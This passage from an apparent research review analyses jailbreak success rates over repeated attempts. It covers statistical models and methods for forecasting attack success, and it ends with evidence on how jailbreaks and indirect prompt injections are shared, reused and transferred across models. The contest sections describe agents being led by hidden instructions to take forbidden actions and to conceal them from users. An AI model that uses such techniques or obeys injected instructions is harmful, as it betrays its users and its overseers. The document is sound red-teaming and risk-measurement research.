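where B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α+β) is the constant that makes the total probability equal to one. The average of p is α/(α + β). Near zero the density behaves like p^(α−1), so by Schaeffer's theorem the exponent of the power law must be α.

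The exact curve comes from averaging (1 − p)^N over this density. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes the power of (1 − p), from β − 1 to β + N − 1. The integral is therefore another Beta constant, with β + N in place of β:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β+N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)].

Increasing the argument of Γ by α multiplies its value by about N^α when N is large. The second bracket is therefore close to N^(−α), which gives the law that Feng and colleagues use:

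1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 30. The average p is then 0.3/30.3, or about 1%. The exact formula gives success on about 1% of requests at one attempt, 36% at 100, 65.5% at 1,000 and 83% at 10,000. Between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, the share of requests still unbroken falls from 34.5% to 17.4%. It halves because 10^(−0.3) is almost exactly one half, and each further tenfold increase in attempts will halve it again. To succeed on 95% of requests, an attacker would need to allow up to roughly 640,000 attempts at each. If every request had a p of 1%, about 300 attempts at each would be enough.

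The delay comes from requests with a very small p. About 39% of requests have a p below 0.1%, 19% below 0.01%, and 10% below 0.001%. Among requests still unbroken after N attempts, p again follows a Beta distribution, with β + N in place of β, so the average chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + N). In this example, that chance falls from 1% at the start to 0.23% after 100 failures and 0.03% after 1,000.

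The approximate law is inaccurate at small N. With these values, the constant Γ(α+β)/Γ(β) is about 2.76, so the law gives a negative success rate below about 30 attempts. At 100 attempts it gives 31% instead of the exact 36%, and by 1,000 the error is less than half a percentage point. Feng and colleagues correct this by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2. In this example, the corrected law agrees with the exact formula to within a hundredth of a percentage point, even at ten attempts.

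For large β, the constant is close to β^α, so the unbroken share is roughly (β/N)^α once N is well above β. Doubling β then about doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach the same success rate. Halving p on every request has roughly the same effect. A larger α makes the success rate climb faster afterwards. Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but this contradicts their own formula.

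Their measurements show how much α can matter. They attacked two models by randomly changing the text of each request, collected 10,000 answers to every request, and scored them with HarmBench's judge. The fitted distributions imply an average single-attempt success rate of about 5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for GPT-4.1 mini, so the Llama model looks about three times as safe per query. But its α was 0.81, and GPT-4.1 mini's was 0.37. After 1,000 attempts, the attack had succeeded on 97.6% of requests to the Llama model and 92.6% of those to GPT-4.1 mini.

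The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that adds text written by a specially trained model to the request had an average single-attempt success rate of about 27%, compared with 15% for random changes. Its α was only 0.16. Random changes overtook it at 15 attempts, and by 1,000 attempts the trained attack had succeeded on just 75% of requests. It had a high chance of success on some requests and little chance on the rest.

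Real requests need not follow a Beta distribution. Feng and colleagues tested the fit for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, and report that 9 passed. In some of the others, too many requests had a p close to 0 or 1 for a Beta curve to match. A pass is modest evidence, since a test on 159 requests can miss a moderate departure from that distribution.

### Where the power law stops

For one model in the Best-of-N data, Llama 3 8B, −log ASR@N fell faster than any power law would. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack had succeeded on every request within the 10,000 attempts, so no very hard requests remained to slow the average. They are presumably counting successes by the judge's verdicts, before human readers overruled some of them. For each individual request, the chance that every attempt would fail still declined exponentially, as expected.

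The theorem accounts for the case where p never falls below some minimum value, p_min. Even the hardest request then gives way exponentially, and so does the average. For example, if p is spread evenly from 0.1% to 1.9%, its average is again 1%, and about 2% of requests remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. After 10,000 attempts, about one in four million remains unbroken, compared with one in 200 when p is spread evenly from 0 to 2%.

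Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, give a single formula that covers both cases. In the notation used here, for large N,

1 − ASR@N ≈ c × Γ(ν+1) × (1 − p_min)^N × N^(−ν).

The constants c and ν describe how many requests lie close to the minimum. If p_min is zero, the exponential factor equals one and only the power law remains. If p_min is above zero, the exponential factor dominates once N is well past 1/p_min.

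A stronger attack can move a model from one case to the other by raising p on every request. Halder and colleagues found that, without an attack, a small Llama model answered most harmful requests safely almost every time. Under a strong automated attack, it gave a harmful answer about one time in ten even to the safest requests, and the curve no longer followed a power law. A stronger OpenAI model's curve still followed a power law under attack. The judge was a small open model, so some of the Llama model's apparent failures may be false alarms.

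False alarms by the judge can create a minimum p that the model doesn't have. If the judge flags 0.1% of harmless answers as harmful, no request can have a measured p much below 0.1%. The measured curve will then turn exponential at around 1,000 attempts, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the model has no hard requests.

If p is above zero on the hardest request in a finite set, the average must eventually decline exponentially, so a power law fitted to 159 requests can describe only part of the curve. If p is exactly zero on some requests, perhaps because a filter always blocks them, ASR@N levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues allow for this by adding a share π of unbreakable requests, which caps ASR@N at 1 − π.

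A tester may find it hard to tell an unbreakable request from a difficult one. Suppose that 80 of 159 requests have a p of 0.001%, like the hard half of the two-group example. After 1,000 attempts at each, there is a 45% chance that none of the 80 has given way. In that case the curve would seem to have levelled off at about 50%, although 300,000 attempts at each request would break about 95% of those 80.

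## Forecasting many attempts from a small test

Measuring ASR@N directly takes a lot of work when N is large. Ten thousand attempts at each of 159 requests produce about 1.6 million answers, and a judge must evaluate each one. Researchers therefore run a smaller test and use the results to forecast ASR@N for larger N.

A tester may want to forecast how many requests on a fixed list will succeed at least once if an attacker makes 10,000 attempts at each instead of 100. The forecast depends on the hardest requests, because the easy ones have already succeeded in the small test. A developer may instead want to forecast what will happen when many users send untested queries. The danger then comes from rare queries with an unusually high chance of success, which a small test has probably missed.

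### From a fitted line to a fitted distribution

Hughes and colleagues forecast the results for a fixed list by fitting their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and extending it to 10,000. For text attacks, the forecasts missed the measured success rate by 4.4 percentage points on average. The forecasts tended to be too low when the final success rate was high.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons to distrust such forecasts. All the points on the early part of a curve come from the same answers, so an unlucky sample shifts many of them together, but ordinary line fitting assumes the points are independent. The points also differ in precision, but the fit gives them equal weight. Some sets of requests may not follow a power law. Where they do, the law holds only at large N, so a short test may mostly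 measure behavior the law doesn't describe.

The last problem can cause large errors. Suppose the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is 0.8/N + 0.1/N^0.1. That share is 90% after one attempt and 16% after ten. On logarithmic axes, a straight line through those two points reaches 0.09% at 10,000 attempts, but the true figure is 4%. The line is too steep because the first term causes most of the early drop. By 10,000 attempts, nearly all of the remaining share comes from the second term, which shrinks slowly.

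Kazdan and colleagues, and later Feng and colleagues, avoid the average curve and estimate how p varies between requests. Both groups assume a Beta distribution, whose α sets the exponent of the power law, as the previous section explained. If a request's p comes from a Beta distribution, the chance of k successes in n attempts is

C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β).

Statisticians call this the beta-binomial distribution. A program searches for the α and β that make the counts across all the requests most likely.

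The beta-binomial fit avoids treating k/n as the true value of p. A request with a p of 0.5% produces no successes in 100 attempts 61% of the time, and the fit allows for that. Kazdan and colleagues, including Schaeffer, also criticise the method that Schaeffer and colleagues used, which sorted the values of k/n into bins before fitting a distribution. In a simulation with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, that method put too many requests near zero.

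### SABER and its accuracy

Feng and colleagues call their method SABER. Its most accurate version in most of their tests starts from the success rate already measured at n attempts and extends it with the fitted α:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

This is called the anchored estimator. It does not contain β, so an error in β does not directly affect the forecast. It also starts from a measured point, which corrects for some of the difference between the real distribution and a Beta distribution.

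In the earlier example with α = 0.3 and β = 30, 64.2% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts. For ten times as many attempts, the formula multiplies this share by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.50, and so forecasts that 67.8% of requests will be broken by 1,000 attempts. The exact figure is 65.5%. Applying the small-N correction from the previous section to both n and N removes most of the difference.

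To test the method, Feng and colleagues ran three attacks on two models and graded the answers with two judges, which gave 12 combinations. They collected 10,000 answers to each of 159 HarmBench requests, drew 100 at random, and forecast ASR@1,000 from those alone. They repeated the draw five times. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive method that takes k/n as each request's true p. The table shows the six combinations that HarmBench's own judge graded.

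| Attack | Model | Measured ASR@1,000 | Naive forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the text | GPT-4.1 mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random changes to the text | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Text added by a trained model | GPT-4.1 mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Text added by a trained model | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Request rewritten by a trained model | GPT-4.1 mini | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
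| Request rewritten by a trained model | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

The naive method is easy to beat because its forecast for 1,000 attempts is practically the success rate already reached at 100. If a request has succeeded once in 100 attempts, the method sets its p at 1% and forecasts almost certain success within 1,000. If the request has never succeeded, the method sets p at zero and forecasts that it never will. A straight line fitted to the early part of the curve, as Hughes and colleagues used, is a fairer comparison. Feng and colleagues report that the anchored estimator beat this too.

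SABER was less accurate where a Beta distribution fitted badly. The average error was 1.2 points in the nine combinations that passed the test of fit and 2.9 points in the other three. The largest error was 6 points, for random text changes on GPT-4.1 mini with a language model as judge, where SABER forecast 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%.

That forecast was too low, as were nine of the 12. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency but do not explain it. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous for a developer than forecasts that are too high, because they make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

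Errors in percentage points also look small when attacks have succeeded on nearly every request. For rewritten requests on GPT-4.1 mini, SABER forecast that attacks would still fail on 0.29% of requests, and the measured figure was 0.03%. The forecast was off by only a quarter of a point, but it was about ten times the measured figure. Although this hardly affects an estimate of whether attacks will succeed on most requests, it matters a great deal to anyone extending the same curve to predict when they will succeed on the last few.

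Putting the upper and lower limits of α into the formula gives a confidence interval for the forecast. If those limits were 0.24 and 0.36 in the example above, the forecast would range from 63% to 72% at 1,000 attempts and from 79% to 88% at 10,000. The interval leaves out any error in the measured ASR@n or in the choice of a Beta distribution, so the real uncertainty is greater.

### Where to spend a limited number of attempts

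A tester with a fixed number of attempts can try many requests a few times each or a few requests many times. In simulations by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of α was most stable with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Existing benchmarks rarely contain that many requests. On HarmBench, at 100 attempts per request, the error rose only from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

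Kazdan and colleagues argue against giving every request the same number of attempts. Whether p is 25% or 75% makes no difference to a forecast for 1,000 attempts, because the request will give way in either case. Their program therefore chooses each time among the requests that look hardest and tries the one with the fewest attempts so far. They support this with a calculation for a simpler estimator. If a tester already knew p for each request, the best number of attempts at it would be proportional to

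√(p × (1 − p)^(2N−1)).

This is largest when p is 1/(2N). For a forecast at N = 1,000, most of the effort should therefore go to requests with a p of around 0.05%, and almost none to requests with a p of 2%. Testers do not know p in advance, so the program has to estimate it from the results so far.

In simulations, the uneven allocation helped most when one request had a p of 0.01% and the rest had values between 10% and 30%. On real data, Kazdan and colleagues could not easily separate its benefit from that of the better fit. They checked the forecasts against 10,000 actual attempts per problem. Together, the two changes forecast at least as well as earlier methods for every model, budget and number of attempts they tried. Their tests included maths and coding problems as well as jailbreaks.

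All these methods assume that p for each request stays fixed from one attempt to the next. Kazdan and colleagues exclude jailbreaks that adapt to earlier answers, so a good forecast for random variations is little help in predicting how often an attacker who learns from refusals will succeed.

### The dispute over the hardest requests

A forecast for many more attempts than the test made depends on how many requests have a p very close to zero, and a small test gives almost no information about them. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the distribution the forecaster assumes. Under a Beta distribution, the exponent of the power law settles at α and stays there however many more attempts the attacker makes. Halder and colleagues and Biroli dispute this for different reasons.

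Halder and colleagues' formula, introduced in the previous section, multiplies a power law by an exponential factor. It can be written as

share of requests still unbroken ∝ e^(−μN) × N^(−ν),

where e^(−μ) is the highest chance that any request has of drawing a safe answer. The formula follows from assuming that the share of requests within a small fraction ε of this maximum is proportional to ε^ν. If even the safest request draws a harmful answer one time in ten, μ is about 0.105, and after 100 attempts the exponential factor has cut the unbroken share to about 0.003% of what the power law alone would leave.

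They also built a simplified mathematical model of text generation, borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets. In this model, an attack acts like a magnetic field that pulls answers towards harmful ones. A weak field produces a power-law decline, and a strong one produces an exponential decline. This is a possible mechanism, but a model based on magnets is only indirect evidence about language models.

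Their experiments give more direct support. The shift described in the previous section for a small Llama model also appeared in other open models. The tests covered models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, two sets of harmful requests and two automated methods of writing jailbreak text. The fitted values of μ and ν both tended to rise as the added text got longer. However, their code could not measure unbroken shares below about 0.1%, so the exponential decline is visible over only a short stretch of each curve. They did not test models with extra defences such as filters.

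Biroli accepts neither the constant exponent nor the view that the exponential decline belongs to the model. He begins with the chance that one wording of one request succeeds:

p = e^(−a − h/T), or 1 if this is larger than 1.

Here a is the baseline safety of the request, h is an extra obstacle that varies randomly between wordings, and T is the temperature. Across requests, both a and the logarithm of a number that sets the typical size of h follow normal distributions. A model under a given attack is therefore described by five numbers, which are the averages and spreads of these two quantities and the correlation between them. After averaging over wordings, p is approximately log-normal across requests, meaning its logarithm is roughly normally distributed.

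A log-normal distribution contains fewer requests with a p extremely close to zero than any power law would require, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unbroken share by a larger factor than the last. If the median p is 1% and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 2, about 41% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts, 11% after 1,000 and 1.1% after 10,000. A power law through the first two figures would give about 2.9% at 10,000 and so underestimate the attacker's success.

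### Biroli's evidence

Biroli tested the long forecasts on two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 400 harmful requests. He fitted his law to the results from 100 variations of each request, with 300 answers to each variation. He then forecast the results of a separate run of up to 10,000 variations, with one answer to each.

The table gives the average error in the base-10 logarithm of the unbroken share. An error of 0.3 means the forecast is off by a factor of two, and an error of 0.02 means it is off by about 5%. In the rows marked "both", an answer counts as harmful only if the Granite and HarmBench judges both label it harmful.

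| Model | Judge | Biroli's law | Beta distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Granite | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Both | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Granite | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Biroli's law had the smallest error in every row, and on the 7B model the Beta distribution was no better overall than a plain power law. SABER's good results are consistent with this, because Feng and colleagues forecast only as far as 1,000 attempts and measured error in percentage points. On the 3B model with the Granite judge, Biroli's law and the Beta distribution were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

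He also measured the exponent directly. On the 7B model with HarmBench's judge, it rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.24 at 100, 0.37 at 300, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. An early rise is consistent with a Beta distribution, whose exponent also climbs until N is well past β, but the measured exponent showed no sign of levelling off. If the exponent keeps rising like this in other attacks, that would help explain why both SABER and Hughes's fitted lines tended to forecast too little success.

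SABER's test was small, but Biroli fitted his law to 100 variations of each request, with 300 answers to each variation. That makes 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as the long run he was forecasting. His results show that the law extends to more variations, but not that it saves a tester any work. His version of the rival method also appears to fit a Beta distribution without the anchoring step that worked best for Feng and colleagues.

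In the long runs, Biroli varied the model's internal representation of each request rather than using ordinary text attacks. He tested random letter changes only in a smaller experiment, with 100 variations of each of 100 requests. The general form of his law held there, but he did not extend that experiment to 10,000 variations. He also acknowledges that he studied only English requests and open models of moderate size, and that the fitted numbers change with the judge.

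Forecasting for requests outside the test is even harder. When Biroli fitted his law to a random half of the requests and forecast the other half, the average error was between 0.02 and 0.07 with the HarmBench judge or with both judges. With the Granite judge on the 3B model, it was 0.46, or nearly a factor of three. The Beta distribution did worse in that case too, at 0.59. With only 200 requests, one or two very hard ones can determine most of the curve at large N, and nobody can tell from one half how hard the hardest request in the other half will be.

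### An exponential end from a short list

This dependence on a few requests is also Biroli's explanation for exponential decline. As the previous section noted, the average over a finite list must end that way. With 400 requests, the share that remains once N is well past 1/p for the hardest one is about

(1 − p_min)^N / 400.

This holds whatever distribution the 400 requests came from. A longer list would probably include a harder request, and the exponential would start later.

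Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of his requests. Each subset followed his law until only its hardest request mattered, and then the share of requests still unbroken began to fall exponentially. This fall began later in larger subsets. For the full list on the 3B model, it began at about 110 attempts with the Granite judge. With HarmBench's judge, it had not begun by 10,000 attempts, where his test ended, and his law predicts a start at about 20,000. The early start with Granite was largely due to false alarms, which made up nearly all the successes that judge counted on the hardest requests.

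The subsets are good evidence about his data, but they do not establish that Halder and colleagues' curves bend for the same reason, because he did not repeat their experiments. His physical model does not cover attacks like theirs, which search step by step for effective jailbreak text. But the arithmetic of a short list applies to any attack, and their tests also used fixed lists of requests.

All of these researchers agree on why the average falls more slowly than the curve for any single request. Halder's formula and Biroli's law both imply that the average over a fixed list of requests eventually falls exponentially. The researchers disagree about whether a strong attack has some minimum chance of success on every possible request, or whether testers could always find a harder request by looking at more of them.

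Running one strong attack on lists of very different lengths would help to show whether p has a true minimum. Suppose the median p under the attack is 10% and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5. If p is log-normal, the hardest of 400 requests should have a p of about 2.5%, and the hardest of 40,000 about 1.3%. The exponential decline should then begin at around 40 attempts for the short list and 76 for the long one. If there is a true minimum, the decline should stop starting later once the list is long enough to include requests close to that minimum. The requests would have to come from the same source, and people would need to check the apparent successes on the hardest ones, because a judge's false alarms would look like a minimum.

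### New queries from many users

Jones and colleagues forecast what happens when users send many more queries than the few hundred or thousand a developer tested. They use the elicitation probability of a query, the chance that its exact wording draws a given harmful behaviour on one attempt. This is p for a fixed wording.

They use it to define several measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query goes to the model once:

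1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

They also forecast how often queries have an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold. These measures can differ widely. If 100,000 queries each have a probability of 0.001%, the aggregate risk is 63%, although no single query is much use to an attacker. The aggregate risk is the same if one query has a probability of 63% and the others never work, but that one query is a reliable jailbreak.

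The average per-query failure rate, p, in a small test predicts either risk poorly, because a few queries may account for most of the danger. If one query in 10,000 has a p of 50% and the rest have a p of zero, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of including no dangerous queries. But a million queries from users would include about 100 dangerous queries and produce about 50 harmful answers.

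Jones and colleagues therefore look at how the highest values of p grow as the number of queries increases. They first convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and rare events, gives a small number of possible shapes for the upper tail of a distribution. They assume one of these, the Gumbel shape. The logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is then close to a straight line for large ψ:

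log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. One query in n exceeds the score at which S equals 1/n, which is −(log n + b)/a. Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

Equivalently, −log p for the worst query falls as a power of n. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of 10^(−6) and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 10^(−4). Then −log10 p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the method's assumption it keeps falling by a third each time n grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 queries should have a p of about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. A developer could therefore use a test of 1,000 queries, in which even the worst works only once in 10,000 attempts, to foresee a query that works about once in 60.

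To forecast aggregate risk, a program simulates a value of p for each of the n queries. It draws most of these values from those measured in the test and the highest ones from the fitted line, then combines them using the formula for aggregate risk.

Measuring a p of one in a million by collecting answers would take millions of attempts at each query. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead computed the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within it. This takes one pass through the model but requires access to the probabilities it assigns to words. The result is only a proxy for the chance that the model gives useful help with something harmful, because the model could give the same information in other words, and someone can find a key word only by supplying the start of the answer for the model to continue.

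### How accurate the forecasts were

For the misuse tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries about each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. The researchers measured how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them responded. They then used tests of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

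Across these settings, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. Among misuse forecasts from 900 samples to 90,000, 86% were this close. This margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% falls within it if the true value is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The average error for worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts missed by much more. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

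The researchers compared the Gumbel method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The simpler method's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the true risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the Gumbel method. A developer would usually prefer to overestimate the risk. Part of the error is unavoidable, because the worst of 90,000 queries differs from one set of 90,000 to another. Relying on only ten scores adds to the Gumbel method's error, since one unusual query in the test can tilt the line.

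Like the bound from a clean test, the forecasts hold only if later queries come from the same source as the tested ones. In these experiments, one model wrote both the tested and the later queries, using the same instruction for each substance. A hundred thousand people would probably write more varied queries, and the most effective might be unlike any in the test. Data from an early release to a limited number of users would help, as Jones and colleagues point out, but would not show how people's queries change over time.

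They also assume that users do not adapt, so each query is sent without regard to which earlier ones worked. In the example above, the best of 100,000 queries has a 1.7% chance of success and adds little to the aggregate risk if sent once. A person who recognised it and kept sending it would have an even chance of getting harmful help at least once after about 40 attempts, if each attempt drew a fresh answer.

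## Exploits that are shared and reused

Someone who finds a query that works can also share it. Security researchers call a working attack an exploit, so a jailbreak becomes an exploit the first time it succeeds. How useful it is to other people depends on its reliability, universality, and transfer. Reliability is the chance that it works again on the same model for the same request. Universality is the share of other requests it works for when a user substitutes them for the original. Transfer is its success on other models.

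Someone who copies a jailbreak to get the same answer from the same model as its finder needs it only to be reliable. For a different request, the jailbreak must also be universal, and for another company's model, it must transfer. All three properties are matters of degree, so calling a jailbreak "universal" requires a cut-off. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets it at a success rate above 75% in at least one of five fields, which include chemical weapons and cyberattacks. It reports such jailbreaks for two of the four flagship models tested in July 2026.

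### One discovery and many copies

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the attempts are independent, which is no longer true once an exploit is published. People can then copy the exploit instead of searching for their own. Their chance of success becomes the exploit's reliability, which can be thousands of times higher than the per-query failure rate.

If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding an exploit, a person who makes 300 attempts has a 0.3% chance of success. If 1,000 people each make 300 attempts, they can expect three successes between them, and the chance of at least one is 95%.

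One of the finders then posts the exploit, and 20,000 people try it once each before the developer patches it. If its reliability is 20%, about what Hughes and colleagues measured for successful random variations, 4,000 of them get harmful help. If its reliability is 75%, 15,000 do. Without the post, 20,000 attempts would have produced 0.2 successes on average. With no change to the model, the share of attempts that succeed rises from about 0.001% before the post to 1.25% over all 320,000 attempts at the lower reliability, or 4.7% at the higher one.

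Copying pays only because some wordings work much better than others. Let p be the chance of success for a given wording. A wording drawn at random works with a probability equal to the average of p, and works twice in a row with a probability equal to the average of p². Among wordings that have worked once, the chance of working again is therefore

reliability = (average of p²) / (average of p).

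The table compares three models with the same per-query failure rate.

| How p varies between wordings | Per-query failure rate | Reliability | Expected successes in 20,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% for every wording | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.2 |
| 20% for one wording in 20,000, zero for the rest | 0.001% | 20% | 4,000 |
| 75% for one wording in 75,000, zero for the rest | 0.001% | 75% | 15,000 |

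As in the earlier comparison of models with equal failure rates, testers could tell these apart only by resending a wording that had worked.

The expected number of successful copies is

(1 − e^(−pM)) × K × r,

where p is now the per-query failure rate, M is the number of attempts the searchers make, K is the number of copies people send before the patch, and r is the reliability. In the example, the chance that somebody finds an exploit is 95%, so at 20% reliability the expected number is about 3,800. Making exploits ten times harder to find lowers the chance of a discovery only to 26%, and the expected number to about 1,040. Ten times as many people searching would bring the chance back to 95%. Patching ten times sooner would cut the successes by a factor of ten, if copies arrive at a steady rate.

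The formula also assumes that everyone who finds an exploit posts it. If each finder has a one-in-three chance of posting, the chance that the exploit becomes public falls from 95% to 63%.

### Jailbreak sharing in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on how the platforms' users had labelled them. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 79% posted only one. Another 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

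Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families of similar text. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in one of these small families, over 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people pass on and vary a jailbreak once it has proved effective. Their tests give this only weak support, because jailbreaks from the large families succeeded 68.5% of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 64.4% for a sample from the small ones. Luck, or where somebody first posted a prompt, may have affected how widely it spread as much as how well it worked did.

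The researchers tested the prompts by asking six models 390 questions on 13 forbidden topics, using five jailbreaks from each large family. Most people who posted jailbreaks on FlowGPT, a large prompt-sharing site, had intended them for GPT-3.5. The best ones also worked on the other models, with average success rates of at least 91% on every model, and five prompts exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The averages over all topics should be read with care because the topics included legal and financial advice, and GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. It answered 5% of the questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak, 52% with an average one and all of them with the best one.

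The dates of posts show how long people shared a jailbreak, not how long it worked. One of the five most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days. To measure effectiveness over time, Shen and colleagues ran the jailbreaks on the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the large families succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. This implies that jailbreaks posted early that year worked for months.

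Some users tried to make their exploits last longer by keeping them private. One family that began on Discord took 142 days to reach Reddit, and the researchers found posters there asking others to avoid detection by keeping the prompts off public platforms. Fewer people can copy a private exploit, but they may be able to use it for longer. Twenty people who each send it five times a day for 200 days make 20,000 attempts, as many as the crowd in the example above.

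### Reuse in public competitions

More recent evidence comes from competitions to attack AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as an email account or a payment system. Many of these attacks are indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a message or a web page. These injections usually aim to make the agent take a forbidden action rather than give a harmful answer, so the success rates do not carry over to jailbreaks in general. An attacker can still reuse a working injection in the same three ways.

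*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest that the company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 of the attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The average success rate per session was 12.7%. Participants got every model to commit every kind of violation they targeted.

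The organisers then kept up to five good attacks for each combination of model and target behaviour, 4,700 in all, and tested them on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten, most models failed on nearly all of them. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's headline finding, that nearly all agents break their rules on most behaviours within 10 to 100 queries, therefore applies to an attacker who already has a stock of proven exploits. An attacker starting without any would probably need more queries.

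Most of the attacks were specific to one behaviour and one model, but some were close to universal. One template, with only the harmful task changed, succeeded for 45% to 58% of behaviours on three of Google's Gemini models and for 33% on two models from other companies.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor that used only hidden instructions. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

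The timing of the successes suggests that the attempts were not independent. For most of the contest, successes on each model grew roughly in line with attempts. On several models they came faster for a stretch between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, when Dziemian and colleagues think participants may have found effective strategies and reused them. One participant used a single template for 63 nearly identical successes across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. The contest is therefore better evidence of how widely one person can reuse an exploit than of how exploits spread between people. The organisers also removed exact duplicates sent to the same model in the same scenario, so the published rates include adapted exploits but not those duplicates.

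Afterwards they resent 2,679 of the successful attacks to every model that could process them. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had worked on a model worked on it again, well above the 20% that Hughes and colleagues found for random variations. A person who has some idea of why an attack works probably writes a more reliable one than a program that scrambles letters.

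Attacks already known to have worked somewhere also succeeded much more often than fresh attempts had during the contest. The success rate rose from 0.5% to 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, from 4.8% to 30% on Kimi K2, and from 8.5% to 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a five- or sixfold increase on each model. The comparison is rough. The collection included attacks that had first succeeded on the model being tested, which raises the rates. It also came mostly from the weaker models, which lowers the rates for the stronger ones.

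Transfer between models was highly asymmetric. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though 25% to 64% worked on less robust models. The 2025 contest showed the same pattern. Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks strong enough to get past good safety training exploit a more basic weakness that most models share.

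Another explanation is that some scenarios are easier to attack on every model. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, so the successful attacks probably came mostly from the easier scenarios. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would distinguish between the two explanations. Whichever is right, an exploit for the most robust model on the market is likely to be useful to people who attack other models.

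These figures are for models from 2025, and participants had advantages that real attackers often lack, including being able to see the agent's earlier conversation. Gray Swan has since repeated the contest with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### What a stock of known jailbreaks adds

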